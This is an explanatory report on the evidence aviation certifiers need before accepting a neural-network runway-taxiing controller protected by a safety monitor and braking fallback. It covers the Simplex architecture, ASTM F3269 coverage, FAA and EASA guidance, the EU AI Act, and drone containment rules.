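# What evidence a certifier needs before accepting an AI controller behind a safety monitor

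## How a monitor and fallback work, and what a certifier checks

In runtime assurance, a trusted component watches an untrusted controller and overrides it when danger is near. Control engineers developed the method in the 1990s for industrial and defence software. Aircraft makers and standards bodies now propose it for machine-learning controllers, whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in advance. Before an aircraft with such a controller enters service, a certifier must decide whether the maker's evidence meets the rules. The certifier is the aviation authority, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or an organisation acting for it. The maker can offer evidence about the learned controller, the equipment that monitors and overrides it, or both, and specialists still disagree over how much evidence each needs.

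### An aircraft that steers by camera

In an experimental design that recurs throughout the research, an unmanned aircraft follows the runway centreline without a pilot's help. A camera on the wing sends video to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on examples. From each frame, the network estimates the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's (the heading error). A conventional controller turns these two numbers into steering commands. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version of the network with about 100 layers and more than two million weights. Although the network doesn't steer the aircraft itself, a wrong estimate produces wrong steering, so it makes sense to treat the network and the conventional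 controller as one AI controller.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how an aircraft moving at 25 knots could have an accident on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. The aircraft first exceeds its permitted offset from the centreline and then, if nothing corrects it, runs off the side of the runway. The controller may have malfunctioned, or the painted markings may be invisible. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran an automated search for such cases in a flight simulator. They found conditions in which Boeing's version of the system steered the aircraft far from the centreline or off the runway. Retraining on those results eliminated several of the failures, but it can only address failures that someone has already found.

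*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a safeguard that Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, put around a network of this kind. Monitors estimate the aircraft's position by other means, and a manager issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. To provoke errors, the team used badly trained networks. One had trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another had trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Runs like these show that the safeguard can work, but not how often it would fail.

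### The parts, and which of them need trust

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, set out a general layout for such systems, taken from the draft second edition of an industry standard for aircraft. Sensor data first reaches an input manager, which checks it for validity and consistency before any trusted part may use it. On the runway it might reject a satellite position reading that jumps fifty metres in a tenth of a second. These checks need to stay separate from the AI controller's preparation of its data. Developers routinely crop, scale or normalise images before a network receives them, and Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, warn against giving the monitor the same prepared images. The preparation software would then need the same level of rigour as the monitor, or the monitor would rely on unverified code whose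 mistakes it is supposed to catch.

The AI controller, which standards call the complex function, is the one part of the layout that nobody has to trust.

The safety monitor decides when to override the network. A monitor can examine the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the state of the aircraft. The Collins design relies mainly on the aircraft's state. Its preferred monitor calculates cross-track error from satellite navigation. If that signal is missing or less accurate, a conventional vision program looks for the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. If both are unavailable, an inertial unit estimates the current position from the last good one by integrating measured accelerations. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, and the design uses it to let the network regain control after a temporary intervention.

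The trigger threshold is the measured condition at which the monitor acts. A braking aircraft keeps rolling, so the threshold has to leave room for it to stop, and engineers calculate it from what the fallback can still achieve. The switch then carries out the monitor's decision, for which it needs a single unambiguous instruction. Its designers also have to prevent it from switching rapidly back and forth between controllers when the measured condition stays near the threshold.

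The last component is the fallback, the verified controller or action that takes over, which here is braking. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless halts. Cofer includes avoiding needless stops in the aircraft's safety requirements, so false alarms (the monitor acting when it should not) do harm, as missed detections more obviously do. Braking is also not safe in every state. A fallback's recoverable set is the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe, and an aircraft close to take-off speed near the end of a runway may already be outside it.

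The monitor, switch and fallback together make up the safeguard. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, they and the input manager must be developed as rigorously as the AI controller would otherwise have to be. In principle, then, the safeguard doesn't reduce the work. It helps only if it is easier to verify than the network, and Cofer flags this as a potential problem because engineers may not be able to define monitors and backups that are less complex to verify than the learned component. The Collins safeguard is already fairly complex, with several position sources, a selector and a contingency manager, but most of it is conventional software of a kind that certifying bodies know how to examine.

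### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement descends from Simplex, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They developed it for factories and defence systems where upgrading the software was considered too risky. Running identical copies on several computers and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem, because the copies share every design error. Voting also creates what the paper calls the upgrade paradox: a new version installed on a minority of the computers is outvoted, while one installed on a majority takes control along with any bugs it contains. Simplex instead keeps a trusted controller alongside the new one. It divides the states of the physical system into operational states, mishap states (those that involve damage or injury) and hazardous states in between, and it monitors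 whether the system leaves the operational states. For a demonstration, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software. The new software could improve the balancing but could not degrade it.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) analysed the control problems that such switching raises and applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" summed up the principle in its title and applied it to aerospace. According to Foo's slides on the article, Sha argues that reliability depends less on having diverse versions of a program than on having one simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions.

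Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the logic with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange items, not add, delete or alter them. The system checks its output in a single pass through the list and runs the slow program if the output is out of order or late. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

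Steering is harder, because often no one can say whether a particular command is correct. Sha proposes rejecting a command if it might carry the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable, and otherwise allowing it. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws. He says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part or the architecture software, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers have assumed.

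The 1995 report also explicitly assumes that someone can observe the state of the physical system, which matters a good deal for learned controllers. In a chemical plant, instruments measure that state. On the runway, the network's job is to work out the aircraft's position, so checking the network against its own estimate would be circular. The Collins safeguard avoids this problem because satellite and inertial sensors can also determine the position. Where a network recognises things that no other instrument can measure, the assumption fails and the Simplex argument no longer holds.

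### Hazards, severity and rigour

A certifier starts from what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives makers of large transport aeroplanes one acceptable way to assess this. It is non-binding guidance, and the underlying rule covers taxiing as well as flight. Small unmanned aircraft come under other rules. The applicant identifies each failure condition, meaning a state caused by one or more failures or errors that affects the aircraft or people. The applicant then assigns the condition a severity class, which determines how rare it must be. The class also sets the development assurance level, which grades the rigour of the process for building the function from A to E.

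| Severity class | Typical effect | How often it may occur | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Not expected in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Several times across a number of aeroplanes of the type | C |
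| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aeroplane | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The severity class of a runway excursion depends on the circumstances, since a slow drift onto grass may hurt nobody but leaving the runway at high speed can kill people. The FAA has a separate policy statement on how to classify failures that lead to runway excursions.

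For the top row, engineers usually translate the words into a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, as *Modelling software design diversity* notes, or one occurrence in a billion hours for each catastrophic failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition at that rate would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once. Testing alone cannot realistically confirm such a figure. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) says an autonomous control system may require hundreds of billions of test hours.

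In its guidance, the FAA also tells applicants to assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. It counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats both the AI controller and its safeguard, therefore counts as a single failure, and the applicant has to prove that no such condition exists.

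Development assurance deals with mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, which, unlike hardware failures, do not result from wear or occur at random. Engineers address these mistakes by following a disciplined process, with the rigour set by the assurance level. A trained network does not fit well into this division between design mistakes and random failures, because its errors come from its design but how often they occur depends on what the camera sees. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted technique for calculating the failure rate of such a component, and no agreed way to demonstrate the assurance it has achieved.

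### Why the usual software evidence says little about a network

Under DO-178C, the guidance document for conventional aircraft software, developers are expected to show that a program meets its requirements and to provide confidence that it does nothing else. They do this mainly by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement and by measuring structural coverage, the extent to which tests based on the requirements exercise the code. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* explains that, for the most critical software, tests must invoke every entry and exit point, drive every decision to every outcome, and give every condition in a decision each of its values. The full criterion also requires evidence that each condition can change the decision on its own. Someone has to account for any code that no test has reached, because it may hide an unintended function.

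Tracing fails for the runway network because its ability to follow a centreline comes from two million weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The source code multiplies and adds, and would look much the same if the network recognised birds. Coverage fails for a related reason. The code has few meaningful branches, so a handful of images may exercise nearly all of it. Some researchers count activated neurons instead, but Goodloe considers that measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful.

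The underlying problem is that the network has no proper specification. Goodloe asks what, apart from gigabytes of pictures, would specify a hummingbird. The runway case is easier because the right answer is a distance that surveyors can measure, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels should produce which distance. A requirement on the whole aircraft, such as staying within a stated offset of the centreline, is easy to write and to check during operation, so a monitor can have a proper specification.

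### Randomness, opacity and unforeseen inputs

Discussions of learned controllers often describe them as unpredictable, a word that covers three separate problems.

Randomness means that the same input can produce different outputs at different times. It arises in software that draws random numbers or keeps learning in service, like the adaptive autopilot that an FAA specialist contributed to F3269 as a worked example. The runway network learned offline and its weights are fixed, so the same image yields the same estimate, apart perhaps from tiny rounding differences between processors. Developers can often remove randomness by fixing the weights before approval.

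Because the network is opaque, an inspector cannot read it to see why it produces its outputs, so design review does not work. Tools that explain those outputs may help developers debug the network or investigators reconstruct an accident, but Goodloe doubts that these uses do much for assurance. A safeguard still works fairly well when the network is opaque. Sha gives the example of hospital patients who control their own infusion of potentially lethal painkillers. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump system must still be certifiably safe.

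Unforeseen inputs are the hardest of the three problems. A network could be perfectly repeatable and legible and still misjudge afternoon shadows because all its training images were taken in the morning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Networks also pick up accidental cues, such as the snow in the background that one system used to tell bears from dogs. Detectors that warn of unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness. Their measured accuracy holds only if the unfamiliar inputs in the test set represent those that will appear in use, and nobody can check that before deployment.

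### Which burdens move

A monitor and fallback provide some of the safety evidence that can't be obtained for the AI controller itself. The certifier's main question is which evidence can come from them and which must still come from the controller.

As Fenn and colleagues read existing aviation practice, an AI function behind a level A safeguard must still meet at least level C. The applicant must also show that the safeguard correctly detects every failure condition of the AI function under all operating conditions, and that no failure of the AI function can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could achieve the last of these, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two. Nagarajan and colleagues describe F3269 more permissively, as an alternative route for functions that lack the usual development evidence altogether. The two accounts may differ partly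 because of what the monitor watches. A monitor that tracks the aircraft's position only needs to detect wrong estimates that carry the aircraft towards the edge, while there is still room to stop.

Even on the permissive reading, the AI controller's own record still matters. A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard must act to prevent harm. If demands arise at a rate *r* per hour and the safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of them, accidents occur at about *r* × *p* per hour. If that rate must stay below 10⁻⁹, a network that creates one demand every 1,000 hours requires a safeguard that fails on fewer than one in a million demands. If the network creates one demand only every 100,000 hours, the safeguard must fail on fewer than one in 10,000. Better training therefore makes the safeguard's requirement easier to meet, provided that the maker can support its figure for *r*.

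The calculation also requires *p* to describe the demands that really occur. If the satellite signal drops out while standing water hides the painted line, the network and the vision monitor that has taken over from satellite navigation both lose the centreline. A failure rate measured on dry runways would be far too low for these conditions. The only way to know how often they arise is to study the conditions in which the network itself fails.

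## What aviation rules and the EU AI Act ask for

Neither the FAA nor its European counterpart has adopted a general rule that lists the evidence needed for an AI controller behind a safety monitor, although Europe has specific requirements for systems that keep drones inside a permitted area. The binding rules are broader. In the United States, an aircraft maker must show that each system performs its intended function and that the risk from its failures is acceptable, whatever technology the system uses. The maker and the authority use industry standards, official guidance and agreements for the individual project to settle how to show this. Most documents on learned components deal with how to show compliance, and several are still drafts.

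### ASTM F3269 and the rigour of the safeguard

The standards organisation ASTM International publishes F3269, the only standard written specifically for runtime assurance. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Compliance is voluntary, so the mandatory clauses bind only applicants who claim to comply, and the authority still has to accept their choice to use the standard. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft of all sizes and says it may also suit parts of manned aircraft and ground systems.

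The applicant derives requirements for the safeguard from the standard, writes them into the specification of the larger system (the aircraft, or whichever part of it the safeguard protects), and then verifies and validates them by accepted engineering methods. A certifier therefore receives requirements for the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback, along with evidence that the design meets them and a statement of the limits within which the aircraft stays safe. ASTM counts any violation of those limits, such as running off the runway, as a failure of the runtime assurance system, even if the network made the error. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, which needs its own evidence.

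The rule that the safeguard must match the rigour the AI controller would otherwise need comes from Nagarajan and colleagues' account of the draft. ASTM words the requirement differently in the scope of the published standard. The parts must meet the level "dictated by a safety assessment process", for which ASTM refers applicants to the usual aerospace methods. The two versions require the same level when only the safeguard can prevent a wrong steering command from causing an accident. They may differ when something else also protects the aircraft. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues describe one of the standard's worked examples, an adaptive autopilot, as having both an automatic fallback and a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. An assessment might give the pilot some credit and set a lower level for the automatic parts. The runway aircraft has no pilot, so its safeguard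 would have to meet the full level under either wording.

ASTM expects much less of the AI controller. The complex function can be a neural network or a commercial program with no available source code. The 2017 edition went a little further. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), in its marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows the text deleted from the scope. That text includes advice that the manufacturer should design, test and validate the complex function so that it performs as intended, and a warning that repeated use of the fallback in a single mission may indicate that the complex function is performing badly.

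### Coverage on the runway

F3269 limits the AI controller mainly through coverage. An operating point is one combination of conditions in which the controller might run, and ASTM counts it as covered only if both a monitor and a fallback work there. If the monitors cover the sets of operating points *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and the fallbacks cover *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, the coverage of the whole system is

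(*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …).

The designer chooses the dimensions that describe an operating point, such as speed or sensor range. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the applicant starts from everything the AI controller is meant to do and looks for gaps. The applicant then closes each gap by developing another monitor or fallback, or by forbidding operation there.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the runway aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, is moving at 25 knots (12.9 metres per second), and brakes in a straight line once the monitor triggers. Sensing, deciding and switching take one second in all. On a dry runway, where the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, the aircraft covers 13 metres during the delay and another 41 while braking. If it is pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline, it moves 2.8 metres sideways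 over those 54 metres. The monitor therefore has to act before the aircraft is 7.2 metres from the centreline.

On a wet runway with half the braking, the aircraft needs 96 metres to stop and drifts 5 metres, so the threshold drops to 5 metres. At a heading error of 6 degrees, the drift is 10 metres and the threshold falls to zero. A monitor that triggers on the offset would then act too late even if it measured the offset perfectly, and the operating point is outside coverage. The applicant could add a monitor that triggers on the heading error before it grows that large, let the fallback steer as well as brake, or limit speed in the wet. At 15 knots the aircraft would drift 3.9 metres, which leaves a threshold of about 6 metres.

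The source of the position data also matters. An inertial unit whose acceleration readings are off by a constant 0.02 metres per second squared misplaces the aircraft by 1 metre after ten seconds and 4 metres after twenty, because the position error grows with the square of the time. On the wet runway with a 3-degree heading error, this error uses up the 5-metre margin in about 22 seconds. The table lists these cases, all at 25 knots and 3 degrees except the last row. It does not account for errors in the satellite and vision measurements.

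| Conditions | Monitor that works | Fallback that works | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry runway, good satellite signal | Satellite | Braking | Yes, with a threshold up to 7.2 metres |
| Wet runway, no satellite signal, line visible | Conventional vision | Braking | Yes, with a threshold up to 5 metres |
| Wet runway, no satellite signal, line under water | Inertial | Braking | For about 22 seconds |
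| Near take-off speed, little runway left | Satellite | None | No |

The third row shows why a ban on operation is hard to enforce. The applicant can prohibit taxiing on flooded markings without a satellite signal, but the ban depends on a person or system detecting the flood. In this case, the safeguard could order a halt as soon as both better sources disappear.

A certifier should also check whether the formula hides a mismatch between monitor and fallback. ASTM's definition is satisfied at a point if some monitor and some fallback work there. Nagarajan and colleagues give the stricter condition that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable fallback. If the only working monitor can command only "slow", but preventing the accident requires "halt", the point still counts as covered under the formula even though the aircraft leaves the runway. It is therefore safer to ask for a list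 that pairs each monitor with the suitable fallbacks it can trigger.

The applicant can do much of this analysis without knowing anything about the network. Low sun and odd shadows may cause the network to steer badly, but the satellite monitor works equally well in any light, so the applicant doesn't have to list those conditions as operating points for that monitor. Coverage shows that a suitable monitor and fallback exist, but not how often they fail when needed.

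### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA set out its plans for learned components in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap places no duties on applicants. The FAA expects its existing general rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for what it calls learned AI, meaning components whose training ends before they enter service. It doesn't expect its guidance on software and complex hardware to be adequate, because that guidance relies on tracing. Components that keep learning in flight are a lower priority and may need new regulations.

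Until better guidance exists, applicants and the FAA agree on criteria through issue papers, which record a certification question and its resolution for one project. The criteria can appear in special conditions, which are legally binding requirements for a particular design with novel features. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer contrast this approach with the European preference for settling standards first. The FAA's approach lets a project start without waiting for a standard, but the next applicant can't be sure of getting the same criteria.

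The FAA planned to turn this experience into general policy. It scheduled drafts of two documents for completion by the end of 2024: a statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo listing points to discuss. Position papers on particular uses were to follow in early 2026, and formal advisory circulars had no date. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in February 2026 would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process, creating stable policy on certain subjects, and using industry standards as much as safety allows.

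In the roadmap, the FAA treats runtime assurance as a research topic and raises three questions about any such system. The first is whether the designers got the evaluation model right. In the runway example, this model includes the braking, delay and sensor error they assumed when calculating the threshold. Another question is how confident anyone can be that the backup guarantees safety.

The last and most awkward question is why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. The answer is easy if the backup only brakes, since a stopped aircraft is safe but useless. It is harder if the backup is a conventional program that could follow the centreline for the whole length of the runway. The maker might reply that the network copes better with worn paint or bad light, but then the backup is weakest in the conditions where the network is most useful, and there may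 be a gap in coverage there. A backup that does less than the AI controller but works in all conditions is easier to defend.

The FAA also expects the applicant to address the network itself, which none of these questions covers. For a learned network, it asks how someone can assure that the model performs as expected and that the integrated system mitigates any unexpected deviations. An effective safeguard addresses only the second point. For the first, the FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the AI component by itself, followed by system and aircraft tests to analyse failures. It recommends testing at several levels because the usual method of listing each way a part can fail and tracing the effects may not work when nobody can identify the network's anomalous behaviour in advance.

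The agency also wants to start where mistakes would do the least harm. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small unmanned aircraft, even for a system that could lead to loss of control. The same controller on an airliner would need a far higher level. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

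The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It assesses runtime assurance alongside verification methods and contingency management, and concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in both assurance frameworks and certification processes. It recommends new standards and processes specific to AI. A second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), builds a structured safety argument for a level A runway system. An applicant can cite both reports as research, but neither creates an accepted way to comply.

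### EASA's concept papers and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published much more detailed expectations for the learned component. Its concept papers are guidance ahead of rulemaking and do not bind applicants by themselves, but EASA can give them legal force in individual projects through special conditions. By 2023, it was already doing this with the first two papers.

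Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Its central requirement is learning assurance, meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the trained model performs on inputs it has not seen. In a later step, safety risk mitigation, the applicant considers whether learning assurance and explainability leave too much risk and, if so, adds a layer of protection against the remaining risk. One option is runtime assurance, which monitors the AI's output in real time and can hand over to a conventional backup.

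The applicant must also prepare for continuous assessment by deciding which data to record in operation and using them to check that the design assumptions still hold. For the runway aircraft, one such assumption would be about how often the network drifts towards the threshold.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions an authority might ask an applicant. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, how the applicant selected and labelled its data, and how it will detect degraded performance or changes in the incoming data after deployment. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It says that a tool approved organisations use in their work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This applies to tools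 on the ground and would be hard to extend to steering, because a runway monitor detects when the aircraft approaches a limit but doesn't check whether every command was correct.

Which documents apply depends on the level of automation. At EASA's Level 2, the AI acts automatically under human oversight, while Level 3 has little or no real-time human intervention. Unless a remote operator supervised it closely, the unpiloted runway aircraft would be at Level 3, which Issue 2 does not cover. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge). The agency took comments until 12 August.

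*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the opening chapters of Issue 3, describes two ideas relevant to safeguards. The first is that, for Level 3, an independent "operational oversight system" could replace a watchful human. This system resembles a safety monitor, but its stated purpose is to meet the legal requirement for effective human oversight. The second is a credit for net safety benefit. If the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the AI's required assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures or below a fixed minimum. The credit depends on what the AI contributes to safety, so adding a monitor to a controller that brings no such benefit would not earn it.

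EASA has also begun to write rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment containing what it calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes a framework that would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would forbid learning in operation. Developers would train offline and introduce new versions through controlled changes. They would also have to define the system's operational domain, show that the training, validation and test data represent it, set measurable performance indicators and keep traceable records. Because of the limit on criticality, a runway controller whose failure could kill people might not win approval in the first years, even with thorough evidence.

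Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people. A maker of an unpiloted aircraft therefore has an early draft of the relevant guidance but no proposed rule for its level of automation.

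### The unfinished machine-learning standard

An industry standard could fill part of this gap in both the United States and Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the American and European aerospace industries, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee is drafting a document on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first two publications were a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024, according to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

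The standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December, according to the bibliography of *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Even once published, it would be voluntary until an authority accepted it as a way to comply. It also differs in purpose from F3269, which is about containing a function that lacks the usual development evidence, whereas the new standard is about producing such evidence for a learned function.

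### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest product requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, and apply to high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many AI components that perform a safety function in a regulated product.

Article 11 requires the provider of such a system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep the documentation up to date. It must describe the system's architecture, the origin and characteristics of its training data, the test methods and metrics, and the known limits of its performance, and it must include signed and dated test reports. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor its operation. On the runway, a useful log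 would record each intervention, along with the network's estimate and the monitor's measurement at that moment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A monitor and braking system would fit that description well. But the clause allows redundancy without requiring it, and it concerns only robustness. Even with an effective monitor and brakes, the provider would still have to document the training data and declare the system's accuracy.

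These articles apply to aircraft indirectly. The Act puts aviation in a group of sectors with their own approval systems, and most of its requirements do not apply directly to products in that group. Instead, as EASA explains, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is the first step in doing so, and EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic services, aerodromes and drone traffic among those that may need to change.

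As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for its rules on high-risk AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. When an aircraft maker must submit a file in this form depends on when EASA and the Commission finish the aviation rules, not on either of these dates.

### How much evidence a safeguard replaces

The texts differ most on how far a good safeguard excuses the applicant from producing evidence about the AI controller itself.

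| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Evidence still needed about the AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary; an authority may accept it | Possibly very little |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | The roadmap is a plan; special conditions bind one design | Whatever the project agrees, probably including separate tests of the AI |
| EASA concept papers and NPA 2025-07 | Guidance and a proposal; special conditions can give the guidance force | Learning assurance, scaled to the risk |
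| ARP6983/ED-324 | Unpublished draft in October | Development evidence for the learned component |
| EU AI Act, Chapter III, Section 2 | Binding law, but indirect for aircraft | Full documentation; a backup counts towards robustness |

F3269 is the most permissive, but an applicant may not be able to take full advantage of that. The safety assessment still needs a figure for how often the network creates a demand on the safeguard, and without evidence about the network, the cautious assumption is a high rate. Even at one demand per hour, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would let the safeguard fail no more than once in a billion demands. No test programme could confirm that, so the applicant would need either an unusually strong proof of the safeguard or some evidence about the network.

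In Europe, the bigger reduction in required evidence may come from lowering the assurance level. Fenn and colleagues find a drop from level A to level C in existing practice. If EASA accepted the same drop for a learned controller, its principle of proportionality would also reduce the learning assurance required. The maker would avoid the most demanding evidence about the network but would still need to show that its data represented the runways, weather and light in which the aircraft would operate.

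A maker can add a monitor to a finished network and can often improve the monitor later. It is much harder to reconstruct where two-year-old training images came from, who labelled them and which conditions the collection missed. A maker that relies on F3269 at home and later seeks European approval may therefore have a sound safeguard but need to retrain its network on properly recorded data.

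## Approvals already given to controllers behind a safeguard

Regulators of small drones, insulin pumps and driverless road vehicles have rules for accepting controllers that nobody has fully verified. The maker of the runway aircraft could cite any of these rules as a precedent. A certifier would want to know why the regulator was satisfied before giving the precedent much weight. The regulator may have trusted the safeguard, but it may also have relied on the ground below being empty, the process being slow or the machine being able to stop.

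### Keeping a drone inside its area

In Europe, moderate-risk drone operations fall into a "specific" category, and the operator usually needs an authorisation for the particular operation. The operator assesses the risk with a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), which grades the operation from I to VI on a scale called SAIL and requires more evidence at higher grades. SORA also covers containment, meaning how reliably the drone stays out of neighbouring areas where a crash would do more harm. The operational volume is the airspace the operator plans to use. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around that volume where a crash is still acceptable.

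EASA's containment requirement, Light-UAS.2511, sets extra conditions for drones that fly beside much riskier areas. The chance of leaving the operational volume must be acceptable, and no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer. If software errors could do so, the maker must develop that software to a standard EASA accepts. Cheap autopilots and learned ones would often fail this last condition. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) offers another way to meet it, which is to fit a flight termination system that brings the drone down, typically by cutting power to the motors. If the maker segregates this system from the flight controls, EASA considers the conditions on single failures and software met, so the applicant does not have to show anything about the autopilot's code for containment.

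The applicant demonstrates segregation with a design checklist. A termination command from the ground needs its own transmitting unit, its own receiver on the drone and a different frequency band from the steering commands. A system that triggers automatically needs its own source of position data. It may share the drone's power supply, because a drone that loses power should come down inside the permitted area, but a faulty voltage must not disable termination while the drone keeps flying. EASA doesn't require the two position sources to use different technology, because it considers that requirement disproportionate given the system's modest reliability target. Two satellite receivers would pass, although a single jammer could disrupt both.

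The target is fewer than one failure in 100 flight hours. For an operation at SAIL II, EASA takes the rate of losing control as below 10⁻² per flight hour and assumes that about a tenth of those losses would carry the drone out of the operational volume. The rest would end in a crash inside it. The rate at which the drone passes the buffer is then below

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

The assumption that one in ten failures takes the drone out of its area suits conventional malfunctions, after which a drone usually tumbles or drops. A learned navigation system can also fail by flying smoothly to the wrong place. If half of its failures took the drone out of the area, the chance of leaving would be five times what the assumption gives. EASA allows the assumption where there is no specific analysis of the design, so an authority could reasonably ask for that analysis for a learned controller.

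The multiplication also treats a failure rate per hour as the probability of failure on a demand. The two are about equal if a hidden fault lasts about an hour before someone finds it. EASA requires a check before the first flight of the day at each site. If faults arise at 10⁻² per hour and the drone flies for eight hours after the check, the chance that termination is unavailable averages about 4 per cent, and the exit rate rises to 4 × 10⁻⁵. EASA also expects the remote pilot to have a way to detect when the system is unavailable, which would bring the exit rate back down if it catches most faults.

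In these simple tests, the applicant triggers the system at least ten times on the bench, ten times on the ground after installation and twenty times in flight. The flight tests cover the lowest and highest operating heights and extend to maximum range, but the drone may record the signal instead of cutting its motors. Finally, the applicant activates the system as many times as it will operate in its lifetime, including pre-flight checks. After any failure, the applicant must find the cause and start again from the bench. Forty successes in a row, the minimum for the first three stages, would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 7 per cent, so most of the statistical weight comes from the lifetime test. Its activations can run in rapid sequence, and it provides more evidence about wear than about unusual flight conditions.

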